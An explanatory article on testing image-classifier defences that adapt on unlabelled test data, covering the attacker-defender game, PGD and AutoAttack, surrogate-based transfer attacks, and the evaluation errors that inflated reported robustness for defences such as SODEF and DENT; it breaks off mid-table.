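# Transfer attacks and adaptive attacks as tests of defences that adapt on unlabelled test data

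## Defences that update themselves on unlabelled test inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but gives a different answer for a second photograph that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early account of the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and found that a change computed for one network can also fool another network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

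Most defences act during training. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. The resulting model is static, meaning that its parameters stay the same from one test input to the next, and an attacker can study it for as long as he likes. A test-time adaptation defence instead optimises its parameters, its activations or the input itself on unlabelled test data before it predicts. Researchers reported large gains in robustness for several such defences, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of them again and found all nine original figures too high. These defences are difficult to test because the standard attacks assume a static model.

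### The attacker's problem

Write f for the model, x for the input and y for its true label. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it caps the change to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 levels on its scale from 0 to 255. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers face no such limit, but defend the convention because a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

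Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Computing it exactly would require finding the best possible δ for every input, which is usually too hard for ordinary networks, so evaluators search for a δ that fools the model. Finding one shows that the model is not robust on that input, but if the search finds none, a better search still might.

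If an attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second attack that breaks 50 of the remaining images lowers that ceiling to 55%, and no further attack can raise it. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Random trials are a poor substitute for a good search. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the defender has the harder task, because a defence is refuted by one working attack and its designer has to show that none exists.

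The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test. Despite the name, it climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the prediction worse.
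3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

Auto-PGD (APGD) sets its step size automatically. It starts with a large step, and whenever the loss stops rising fast enough, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change and an attack that uses only the model's output scores, all with fixed settings. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced both APGD and AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. *Reducing information dependency does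 not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark. But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defences, and they built it for models that do not change.

### One update, worked through

Test-time adaptation was first developed to handle ordinary problems such as fog, blur or a failing sensor. Most later work builds on *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). Tent has no labels to learn from, so it uses the model's own confidence, measured by entropy. For a prediction with class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues observed that predictions with lower entropy are more often right, and that heavier image corruption raises entropy. Tent therefore updates the model to lower the entropy of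 its predictions.

Tent changes very little of the model. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel of features, these layers subtract the mean μ, divide by the standard deviation σ, multiply by a scale γ and add a shift β. A static model keeps μ and σ from training. Tent re-estimates them from the current batch of test inputs and adjusts γ and β by gradient descent on the entropy of the model's predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and Tent freezes everything else. According to *MixTTA* (2026), this is to avoid overfitting and collapse. When Wang and colleagues tried updating all the parameters, the adapted model never beat the unadapted one.

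A toy classifier with classes A and B shows what a single step does. Its last layer produces one normalised number z per image. The score is s = γz + β, with γ = 1 and β = 0 at the start, and the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of the entropy with respect to the score is −s·p(1 − p), so gradient descent on the entropy pushes a score further from zero. Each parameter changes by the step size times a batch average, which is the average of s·p(1 − p) for β and of z·s·p(1 − p) for γ.

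For example, five images could have z = 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, −0.02 and −1.93, with the mean of zero and variance of one that normalisation requires. One of the three images at 0.65 really belongs to B, but an attacker has pushed it across the boundary. An update with a step size of 1, which is large enough to make the effect visible, raises γ to 1.14 and β to 0.044.

| Image | True class | Probability of true class before | After one step |
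|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary images, z = 0.65 | A | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Attacked image, z = 0.65 | B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary image, z = −1.93 | B | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Borderline image, z = −0.02 | A | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The correct predictions became more confident, and so did the wrong one, because without labels the update can't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The borderline image's prediction changed to A because of the rest of the batch. All five images share the same γ and β, and the new shift favoured A. If that image had belonged to B, the same step would have made a correct prediction wrong. Sharing these parameters also keeps the method from being trivial. Wang and colleagues note that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that is already most likely.

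The toy example also suggests that an adversarial input barely past the decision boundary may be classified correctly again when the update moves the shared parameters. If the model misclassifies an input with some margin, the input is likely to stay misclassified, possibly by a larger margin.

Tent worked well on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, artificially damaged photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues measured an error at the highest severity of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% after re-estimating only μ and σ, and 14.3% with Tent. But when the inputs changed from plain handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists many successors, some of which filter out unreliable inputs or replace entropy with another objective. *When Test-Time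 Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) still uses Tent as a point of comparison.

### What these defences change and what they read

Croce and colleagues divide the defences into two families. Input purification alters the input before passing it to an unchanged model. One purifier in their study adds noise to the image, then uses a separate generative network to remove it in ten steps. Another takes two gradient steps on the image to increase the model's confidence in the label it has already predicted. Model adaptation instead alters the model's parameters and normalisation statistics, as Tent does, or its activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. One defence that alters activations adds a small correction to each layer's output, computed anew at test time by gradient descent. Some defences both adapt the model and smooth the input.

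Which data the update uses matters just as much. Many purifiers process one input at a time, so the answer for an image depends on that image alone. Others process a batch. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, use the term transductive for defences that learn an updated model from the test inputs they must classify. A batch defence may restore its original parameters before the next batch, or it may carry the updated ones forward, in which case it is adapting to a stream. Runtime masking and cleansing, which Chen and colleagues examine, takes test inputs singly but belongs with the stream methods, because for each new input it starts from the model left by the previous one and retrains it on the most similar items from a store of adversarial training examples. With a batch or a stream, other people's inputs can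 affect the answer to one's own. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) treats this implicit trust in incoming data as an opening for attack.

In the study by Croce and colleagues, these defences made inference take between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying static model.

### Why designers expected gains

The success of adaptation on corruptions encouraged researchers to try it against attacks. An adversarial perturbation is also a shift between training and test data, and Wang and colleagues ended the Tent paper by suggesting that adaptation could help against attacks. Another motivation was the complaint that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A model that adapts could in principle treat clean and attacked inputs differently and keep its clean accuracy, a benefit that Croce and colleagues list in their conference slides.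 *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021), which presents the defence DENT, went further and claimed a "last move advantage", because the defender always updates after the attacker has submitted an input.

The analogy with corruptions is the weakest of these. Fog does not depend on the model's gradients, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation because this model gets it wrong. Recent results for Tent support this. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy on four sets of images when an attacker perturbs every test input. A normally trained model without adaptation scored between 2.9% and 13.3%, Tent scored between 2.6% and 19.6%, and a robustly trained model without adaptation scored between 28.6% and 44.3%. Some other update rules did far better than Tent in the same comparison, so the result counts against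 plain entropy minimisation more than against adaptation in general.

The argument from timing is harder to dismiss because it describes a real problem for standard attacks. PGD computes its gradient on the current model, but the defence updates that model before it makes a prediction. If the attacker submits a new perturbation, the defence updates the model again.

Gradients can also vanish or mislead the attacker. Croce and Hein show that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches one, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. When the model's prediction is correct, an update that raises confidence moves this probability closer to one and so shrinks the gradient. Differentiating through the update itself can cause further problems, because many repeated steps can make the gradient vanish or explode, and some steps have no useful derivative.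 Attackers replace those steps with a simpler function when computing the gradient, a technique known as BPDA.

A defence's output may also be random, either because the defence adds noise on purpose or because the output depends on which other images are in the batch. A perturbation that succeeds on one random draw can fail on the next, so attackers average gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT).

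All three obstacles can make an attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that misleading gradients may stop the optimiser, but this does not mean fewer harmful perturbations exist. The purifier that boosts the model's confidence in its own label is one example. Croce and colleagues observe that it keeps the underlying model's decision boundary, so any robustness it appears to add must come from hindering the attack's search.

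Two kinds of attack are meant to get past these obstacles. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker holds, then tries it on the real target. It needs no gradient from the defence. For a test-time adaptation defence, the natural surrogate is the static model from which the update starts.

An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of how the defence works. If the defence updates itself, the attacker has to account for the update, for instance by differentiating through it or by running it in advance to see what model it produces.

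An evaluation described as "adaptive" can still miss attacks that break the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had already been tested with attacks described as adaptive. Designers of test-time defences now accept, at least in principle, that they should test against adaptive attacks. For example, *ATAC* (2025), which presents a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP, includes two attacks tailored to the defence's own correction step.

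## Who moves first and what each side knows

Before attacking a defence that updates itself, an evaluator has to decide the order of moves and what each side can see. Chen and colleagues treat the test as a game between an attacker and a defender, scored by a referee. They argue that earlier work left several of the rules unclear.

### One round of the game

The evaluator starts with a labelled training set D and a labelled test batch V, both drawn from the same source. A round then runs as follows:

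1. The defender trains a base model F on D.
2. The attacker receives V with its labels, and also knows D, F and the update rule Γ. He changes each input within the perturbation budget and leaves the labels alone. The result is V′.
3. The attacker sends the defender U′, which is V′ without the labels.
4. The defender runs the update on U′ and obtains an adapted model, Γ(U′). The update may also use F and D, but these stay fixed during the round.
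5. The referee, who has the labels, measures how often Γ(U′) misclassifies the inputs in V′.

The score covers only this batch. A different batch would produce a different model and score, so Γ(U′) can do well in the game even if it would fail on other images.

The attacker's problem is now to

maximise L(Γ(U′), V′) over all V′ within the budget.

Against a static model, the attacker would maximise L(F, V′), and his changes would affect only the inputs. Here they also affect the model, because the defender learns from U′. A pixel change that fools F may therefore not fool the updated model.

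The same game can describe other defences if Γ changes. For a purifier, Γ cleans the input and passes it to an unchanged F. Chen and colleagues also include a defence that may refuse to answer. In that case, Γ selects which inputs to accept, and the referee records the errors on accepted inputs and the share of clean inputs refused.

### Why moving second can help

Hamm and Mehra (2017) showed how much a defender can gain by seeing the attack first. In *Machine vs Machine*, they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a single gradient step, which raised its error from 2.6% to between 44.6% and 98.5%, depending on the step size. After they retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked images, its error under the same attacks fell to between 1.0% and 1.7%. But a new attack, computed on the retrained classifier, worked again. Each side did well against the other's latest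 move but often badly against other moves. Hamm and Mehra concluded that researchers should report results for a pairing of attack and defence, because neither has a meaningful score alone.

They describe the contest as a leader-follower game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. With a static model, the defender leads. He picks the model whose worst case is least bad, and the value of the game is

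min over F of max over V′ of L(F, V′),

known as the minimax value. If the defender could instead choose a model after seeing the attack, the value would be

max over V′ of min over F of L(F, V′),

the maximin value. L measures the defender's loss, so he prefers the smaller number.

Suppose the defender has two models, the attacker has two attacks, and the batch contains ten images. The table gives the number of mistakes each model makes under each attack.

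| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Model B | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Better model for this attack | A, with 2 | B, with 3 | 3 |

A defender who has to commit first picks model A. The attacker replies with attack 2, and the model makes 6 mistakes on the batch of 10, so robust accuracy is 40%. A defender who picks second answers attack 1 with A and attack 2 with B. The attacker's best choice is then attack 2, which causes only 3 mistakes, so robust accuracy is 70%. Picking second helps because A makes fewer mistakes than B under attack 1 but more under attack 2. If A made fewer mistakes under both attacks, the defender would always pick A and would gain nothing by waiting.

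The maximin value is never larger than the minimax value, whatever the numbers in the table. Take any model F₀ and any attack V₀′. Then

min over F of L(F, V₀′) ≤ L(F₀, V₀′) ≤ max over V′ of L(F₀, V′).

The first step holds because the best model against V₀′ does at least as well as F₀. The second holds because the strongest attack on F₀ does at least as much damage as V₀′. The left side does not depend on F₀ and the right side does not depend on V₀′, so the inequality still holds when the attacker picks the V₀′ that makes the left side largest and the defender picks the F₀ that makes the right side smallest. The left side is then the maximin value and the right side is the minimax value.

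A static model has a further handicap, because its developer must choose one F for every batch that will ever arrive. An earlier paper from the same group, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, includes this by averaging over batches. With E for that average, the full comparison is

Suppose the attacker and defender both choose optimally, and let L be the defender's loss. If the defender chooses its model F after seeing the perturbed test set V′, its expected loss is no higher than if it chooses F after the clean test set is drawn but before the attacker perturbs it. That loss is in turn no higher than if the defender must fix F before the test set is drawn. With expectations taken over draws of the clean test set, E[max over V′ of min over F of L] ≤ E[min over F of max over V′ of L] ≤ min over F of E[max over V′ of L].

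The second inequality holds because a defender who can choose a separate model for each batch could choose the same one every time. The right-hand side is the loss of the best static model.

### What the defender loses without labels

The inequality makes test-time adaptation look like an improvement with no downside, and in theory the improvement can be enormous. Chen and colleagues point out that for two-class problems, the maximin value is zero if the models are flexible enough to fit any labelling, because some model will correctly label everything the attacker sends.

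But the defender would need the labels to find that model. In the table, he answers attack 1 with A because A makes 2 mistakes and B makes 7, and he can't count mistakes without the right answers. Hamm and Mehra retrained their classifier on attacked images with their true labels, whereas a test-time update can use only U′. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the game gives no insight into whether a good defence exists that uses only unlabelled data.

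Sometimes the defender cannot recover the missing information. Suppose an image has a single pixel and the attacker has a budget of 8 levels. In one batch the clean value is 100 and the true class is A, and in another they are 112 and B. The attacker can send 106 in both cases, since each clean value is 6 levels away. The defender receives the same U′ both times, so a rule without randomness produces the same model and the same answer, which is wrong for one of the batches. If the batches are equally likely, every rule, including random guessing, has an expected error of at least 50%. The maximin value is still zero, because one model gives the right answer for the first batch and a different model gives it for the second.

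The maximin value is therefore only a lower limit on the loss. What a real defence achieves is the loss of a rule that has to turn U′ into a model, and for the best such rule

maximin value ≤ loss of the best rule Γ ≤ loss of the best static model,

with all three averaged over batches. The left side holds because no rule can choose a better model than someone who sees the labels. The right side holds because a static model is itself a rule, one that ignores U′ and returns F every time. If a static model keeps its average loss under attack below some level, then the constant rule does too.

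This guarantee covers the best rule and says nothing about any particular one. With two models and two attacks there are only four rules without randomness, assuming that the defender can tell the two attacks apart:

| Rule | Mistakes under attack 1 | Mistakes under attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Always B | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| A against attack 1, B against attack 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
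| B against attack 1, A against attack 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The last rule adapts to every attack and is still worse than always using A. A defender who chooses whichever model is more confident could easily end up with this rule if the attacks make the wrong model confident. Croce and colleagues found that some of the adaptive defences they tested were weaker than the static models they were built on.

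### When the attacker knows the update rule

The last-move advantage that Wang and colleagues claimed for DENT also assumes that the attacker can't predict the defender's move. But the defender chose the update procedure when designing the defence. If the update involves no randomness, an attacker who knows Γ, F and D can run it on any batch before sending it and see exactly how the defender will respond.

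To the attacker, the defence is a fixed function that takes in a batch and returns a list of labels, with the update as one stage of the calculation. Its input is much larger than an ordinary classifier's. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a batch of 128 has 393,216. Each evaluation also requires running the update, which may be a whole training procedure. This makes the search for an attack harder, but whether a successful attack exists is the same kind of question as for any static model.

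If a defence handles one image at a time, resets itself afterwards and uses no randomness, it always gives the same image the same label. The base model and the update together therefore form a single static classifier. This classifier may be better than F, but the gain comes from using a more elaborate function, not from the timing of the update, because an informed attacker can anticipate what the update will do.

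A theorem in the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues seems to contradict this. They construct a problem with two normally distributed classes and a training set too small to locate the class centres accurately. They prove that any static model has an error close to 50% under attack, and argue that a suitable Γ brings the error close to zero. Their rule first trains a rough linear classifier on part of D. When an input arrives, the rule tilts this classifier in two ways, so that one version assigns the input clearly to the first class and the other clearly to the second. Because the defender does not have the input's label, the rule tests both versions on labelled training examples that it had held back, and keeps the one that does better.

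When the proof estimates the chance of a misleading comparison, it assumes that the attacked input is independent of the held-back examples. But under the rules of the game, the attacker has all of D and can choose the input after seeing those examples. The defender's rule also takes one input at a time and uses no randomness at test time, so it is in effect a fixed classifier, and the lower bound of nearly 50% should apply to it as well. The advantage therefore appears to depend on training data that the attacker has not seen. A defender who can keep data secret would still have a real advantage, but it would come more from the secrecy than from moving last.

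### What an evaluator has to declare

A robustness figure for one of these defences means little until the evaluator says which game produced it.

Knowing the weights is separate from knowing Γ. Chen and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it makes explicit use of Γ. By that standard, neither of the two attacks they describe from the original tests of runtime masking and cleansing was adaptive. One attacked the base model and transferred the result. The other, called PGD-skip, attacked the model as the defence had left it after the previous input. The PGD-skip attacker has up-to-date weights but does not account for the defence retraining on the new input before it makes a prediction.

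Using a stronger search on the same surrogate does not fill this gap. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* presents SAFER, a defence that combines predictions from several randomly altered views of each image. The paper tests SAFER by adding perturbations to the test stream that were computed in advance on an independent surrogate, once with PGD and once with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 73.10% with PGD and 73.31% with AutoAttack, so the choice of search algorithm made little difference. Neither attack used any knowledge of SAFER, and the paper limits its claims accordingly, leaving a fully informed attacker as an open problem.

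Evaluators can also assume an unrealistically strong attacker. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) is about test-time poisoning, in which an attacker submits inputs that corrupt the update and make the model misclassify other people's inputs. It warns that unrealistic assumptions may exaggerate the danger, and recommends that researchers consider whether the attacker has full access to the model, whether he can see benign users' data, and when his inputs arrive. A strong attacker is still the safer assumption for a claim of robustness, because a defence that withstands him also withstands a less informed attacker with the same control over the inputs.

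Private randomness covers the random choices the defender makes after the attacker has moved, such as the starting weights for retraining. The attacker knows how the defender makes these choices but not their results. He can run Γ with his own random numbers, which produces models similar but not identical to the defender's.

The two-model table shows why randomness can help. Suppose the defender tosses a coin after the attack arrives to choose between A and B. Attack 1 then causes an average of (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 mistakes, and attack 2 causes (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. The defender's worst case falls from 6 to 4.5 without his looking at the inputs. If the attacker knows the result of the toss in advance, he uses attack 2 against A and attack 1 against B, and the average rises to 6.5, which is worse than always using A. Letting the attacker reuse the defender's random seed therefore tests a different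 defence from keeping the seed secret. The example also shows that an improvement over a static model may come from randomness rather than adaptation. Chen and colleagues measured a gain from retraining with fresh randomness, and a fair comparison would give the static baseline some randomness too.

When a service runs for more than one batch, the game has many rounds, and what the defender keeps between them affects the attack. DENT is stateless because it returns to its original parameters for every batch, so an attacker can repeat the one-round attack. Runtime masking and cleansing is stateful because it carries its updated model forward. For a stateful defence, the evaluator must also say whether the attacker can see the stored data and updated models from earlier rounds. Withholding this state protects the defender only if the attacker can't reconstruct it. If the updates use no private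 randomness, an attacker who saw every earlier input could rerun them and get the same model.

The attacks mentioned so far differ in these respects:

| Attack | Model attacked | Uses Γ | Defender's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack on runtime masking and cleansing | Base model | No | Carried forward, hidden |
| PGD-skip on the same defence | Model after the previous input | No | Carried forward, leaked |
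| Adaptive attacks by Chen and colleagues on the same defence | Models the attacker adapts himself | Yes | Carried forward, hidden |
| Adaptive attacks by Chen and colleagues on DENT | Models the attacker adapts himself | Yes | Reset for each batch |

The evaluator must also say how much of the batch the attacker controls. In the one-round game, he may change every input, and the referee scores all of them. On a shared service, he might control only one image out of 128. The update then also depends on the other 127 images, which he may never see. If he can't predict them, they hinder him much as private randomness would. But Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that malicious inputs can change the predictions for benign ones in the same batch, which a referee who scores only the attacked images would miss.

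The last choice is whether the attacker controls the order of the test data. In a naturally ordered game, the attacker receives batches one at a time and must pass them on in the same order. In an adversarially ordered game, he can first collect a large amount of test data, then choose how to group the inputs and when to send them. Chen and colleagues note that all earlier work had used natural order, which favours the defender. They mostly use it too, but in a separate test DENT did worse than its static base models when they sorted the attacked images by class. Order makes no difference to a stateless defence that treats each image separately, but it can matter for any defence that reads a whole batch or learns from a stream.

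## Transfer attacks built on a surrogate model

A transfer attack is the simplest test of a defence that updates itself, because the evaluator searches for perturbations on a static model, where the update can't interfere. Several large robustness gains disappeared under this test. A version of the same test had seemed to confirm those gains in some of the original papers, because small choices in how an evaluator runs it can change the result by several points.

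### The procedure

1. Choose a surrogate S, a static model whose gradients the attacker can compute.
2. For each test image x with label y, run PGD or APGD on the surrogate to maximise L(S(x + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
3. Keep the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, whether or not it fooled the surrogate.
4. Group the perturbed images into batches of the size the defence expects, and submit them.
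5. Let the defence run its update, then compare its predictions with the true labels.

In the notation of the one-round game, the attacker maximises L(S, V′), which doesn't require running Γ, but the referee scores the attack by L(Γ(U′), V′).

Evaluators often repeat step 2 with several losses or surrogates and count an image as broken if any of the perturbations fools the defence. This is fair if the defence treats each image separately and uses no randomness, since an informed attacker could run the defence first and submit only the perturbation that works. If the defence adapts on whole batches, changing one image changes the update for the rest, so the evaluator should combine the successful perturbations into one batch and score that. If the defence is random, each extra attempt gives the attacker another random draw, so some successes will be luck.

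### Why perturbations transfer

Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer even between very different architectures. Two linear models show how this can happen. Suppose a surrogate computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and a target computes x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5x₃, where a positive score means the correct class. The attacker may change each input by at most 1. The best attack on the surrogate lowers x₁ and x₃ by 1 and raises x₂ by 1, which reduces the surrogate's score by 4. The same change reduces the target's score by 2.5, compared with 3.5 for the best attack on the target. Most of the effect transfers because the two models' weights differ in sign only on x₃.

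The next table shows this attack on two images. The first image starts with a score of 2 on both models. The second starts at 4.5 on the surrogate and 2.2 on the target.

| Image | What the attacker submits | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% of the full change, just enough to fool the surrogate | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| First | The full change | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Second | The clean image | 4.5 | 2.2 |
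| Second | The full change | 0.5 | −0.3 |

With the first image, the attack fails against the target if the attacker stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake, but succeeds if the attacker uses the whole budget. The perturbed second image fools the target even though it never fools the surrogate, so an attacker who discards it and submits the clean image misses a successful attack.

A test-time update usually changes the model only slightly. DENT, for instance, keeps nearly all of its base model's weights.

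### Choosing the surrogate

This closeness makes the defence's own base model the natural first choice of surrogate. Attacking it takes no more compute than attacking any static model, and when the base model is public, the attacker already has it.

The base model can be a poor surrogate if its gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues describe this problem in ATLD, a defence that moves each input towards what a trained discriminator classifies as clean. Its designers reported 65.07% robust accuracy. They also found that perturbations from the base model worked less well than perturbations from a different, adversarially trained model, which Croce and colleagues took as a sign that the base model's gradients were masked. The base model's robust accuracy was 65.40% under a 100-step attack but only 7.7% under APGD with two losses. A direct attack on the full defence reduced its robust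 accuracy to 12.6%.

Croce and colleagues therefore recommend also trying other surrogates, such as the models in RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Robust surrogates are useful because adversarial training may already have made the target resistant to perturbations that fool only normally trained networks.

An attacker can also combine m surrogates in an ensemble and maximise their average loss,

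(1/m) Σ L(Sⱼ(x + δ), y).

A perturbation optimised on an average over m surrogate models has to work on several models at once, so it depends less on the quirks of any one. Each PGD step needs m gradient calculations. Averaging can also waste effort if one surrogate is unlike the target, and if the defence's update is small, the base model alone may be closer to the target than any ensemble of other models. A surrogate can also include a shortened version of the defence's update, but the attack then needs gradients through that update.

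### Rewarding confident errors

The first image in the table shows why the loss should keep rising after the surrogate misclassifies it. An update can easily reverse an error just past the decision boundary, and a larger error is more likely to persist despite the differences between surrogate and target.

The usual choice is the margin loss, also known as the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss:

−Z_y + max over k ≠ y of Z_k.

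Z_k is the model's raw score for class k, before conversion to a probability. If the true class has a score of 5 and the best wrong class has 3, the loss is −2. If the attack changes these to 3 and 4, the loss becomes +1, and it keeps growing as the gap widens. Because the margin loss uses raw scores, it also avoids the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy.

For their attack on DENT, Chen and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class. They found this hard to optimise directly, so they ran PGD 14 times per image with substitute losses. Five runs used the margin loss from different random starting points. The other nine used −Z_y + Z_t, with t fixed to a different one of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes in each run. Fixing t stops the search from switching between wrong classes. Every run took 100 steps of size 1/255. For each image, they kept the result that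 gave a wrong class the highest probability on the surrogate. They tested only that perturbation on DENT, so the attack did not benefit from repeated attempts at the real target.

### When AutoAttack returns the clean image

AutoAttack is a bad source of perturbations for transfer attacks unless the evaluator changes what it returns. By default, it returns the original image when its attacks fail or when the model already misclassifies that image. This doesn't affect the static model's score, but in a transfer test the defence receives many unperturbed images, and its robust accuracy on those is just its clean accuracy. The number of unperturbed images increases with the surrogate's robustness.

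Croce and colleagues found this error in the evaluation of SODEF, a 2021 defence by Kang and colleagues. SODEF inserts a neural ODE layer between a network's feature extractor and its final layers. The layer treats the features as the starting point of a differential equation and follows the solution for a fixed time. Kang and colleagues trained the layer to have stable equilibrium points, so that slightly perturbed features should end up close to where the original features do. They built SODEF on a robust classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and reported that robust accuracy rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. They had run AutoAttack on SODEF directly and had also tested SODEF on adversarial examples that AutoAttack generated against the TRADES model.

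On 1,000 test images, Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 53.9% for the TRADES model under AutoAttack. When they transferred AutoAttack's output to SODEF, SODEF's robust accuracy was 60.9%. They then ran APGD on every clean image for 100 iterations with each of three losses and kept the points with the highest loss, whether or not they fooled the TRADES model. SODEF's robust accuracy fell to 52.2%, lower than that of the TRADES model it was meant to improve.

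Unperturbed images were only part of the problem. AutoAttack failed on 539 images, so SODEF received those clean. But SODEF classified 609 images correctly, so it must have been right on at least 70 that the TRADES model got wrong. Some may have been clean images that only SODEF classified correctly. Others were probably weak adversarial examples, because AutoAttack does not go on to increase the attacked model's confidence in a wrong answer.

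SODEF's deficit of 17 images is small, but it also scored lower than the TRADES model under the ℓ₂ norm, which limits the overall size of the perturbation (58.2% against 59.1%). Kang and colleagues had reported that SODEF improved a larger base model from 66.56% to 71.28%. Transferred APGD reduced SODEF's score to 65.02%, and the score fell to 64.20% when an image counted as broken if either APGD or AutoAttack succeeded.

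Croce and colleagues found the same mistake in tests of two purifiers. One, Hedge Defense, changes the image to increase the classifier's loss summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to change than correct ones. The other, by Mao and colleagues, changes the image until randomly altered views of it produce consistent features.

| Defence | Static base model | Transfer with default output | Transfer with highest-loss points |
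|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% |
| Purifier by Mao and colleagues | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% |

Correcting the output removed the whole gain for SODEF and roughly half of it for the other two. In Mao and colleagues' own tests, the purifier had scored 67.79% under transferred AutoAttack but 64.64% under ordinary PGD with 50 steps. This was a warning sign, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. An evaluator who sees such a reversal should check how many of the submitted images differ from the originals.

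### DENT

DENT adjusts normalisation scales and shifts to lower the entropy of its predictions, as Tent does. The stronger version, DENT+, gives each image its own scales and shifts and updates them for six steps. Its objective also rewards varied predictions across each batch, to prevent it from putting every image in the same class. Wang and colleagues used DENT+ to raise one adversarially trained model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%. They ran the attack through the defence, which kept updating during the search.

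Wang and colleagues also tried a transfer attack they called "denying updates", which ran AutoAttack on the static model and submitted only the final perturbations to the batch version of DENT. An adversarially trained model scored 42.0% without DENT and 50.0% with it. A normally trained model, attacked with a smaller budget of 1.5/255, scored 11.6% without DENT and 82.5% with it. They concluded that the attacks had failed to transfer and that the defence still had an advantage from moving last.

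In the second pair of figures, DENT corrected most of the errors that AutoAttack had caused on the normally trained model. Clean images can't explain much of this result, because AutoAttack had fooled that model on most of the test set. But when Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack through DENT, accuracy on the same type of model fell to 21.2%, so the defence was still vulnerable to other errors within the same budget. Since AutoAttack doesn't look for confident errors, the transfer test may mainly have measured how easily an update reverses weak ones.

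Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer test on DENT+ with their 14-run attack. They used seven robust base models, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, and sent the batches in natural order. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained one of the base models with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, AWP base | Gain over the static model, all seven bases |
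|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the static model | 58.0% | – |
| AutoAttack run through DENT | 78.8% | 20.8 to 27.3 points |
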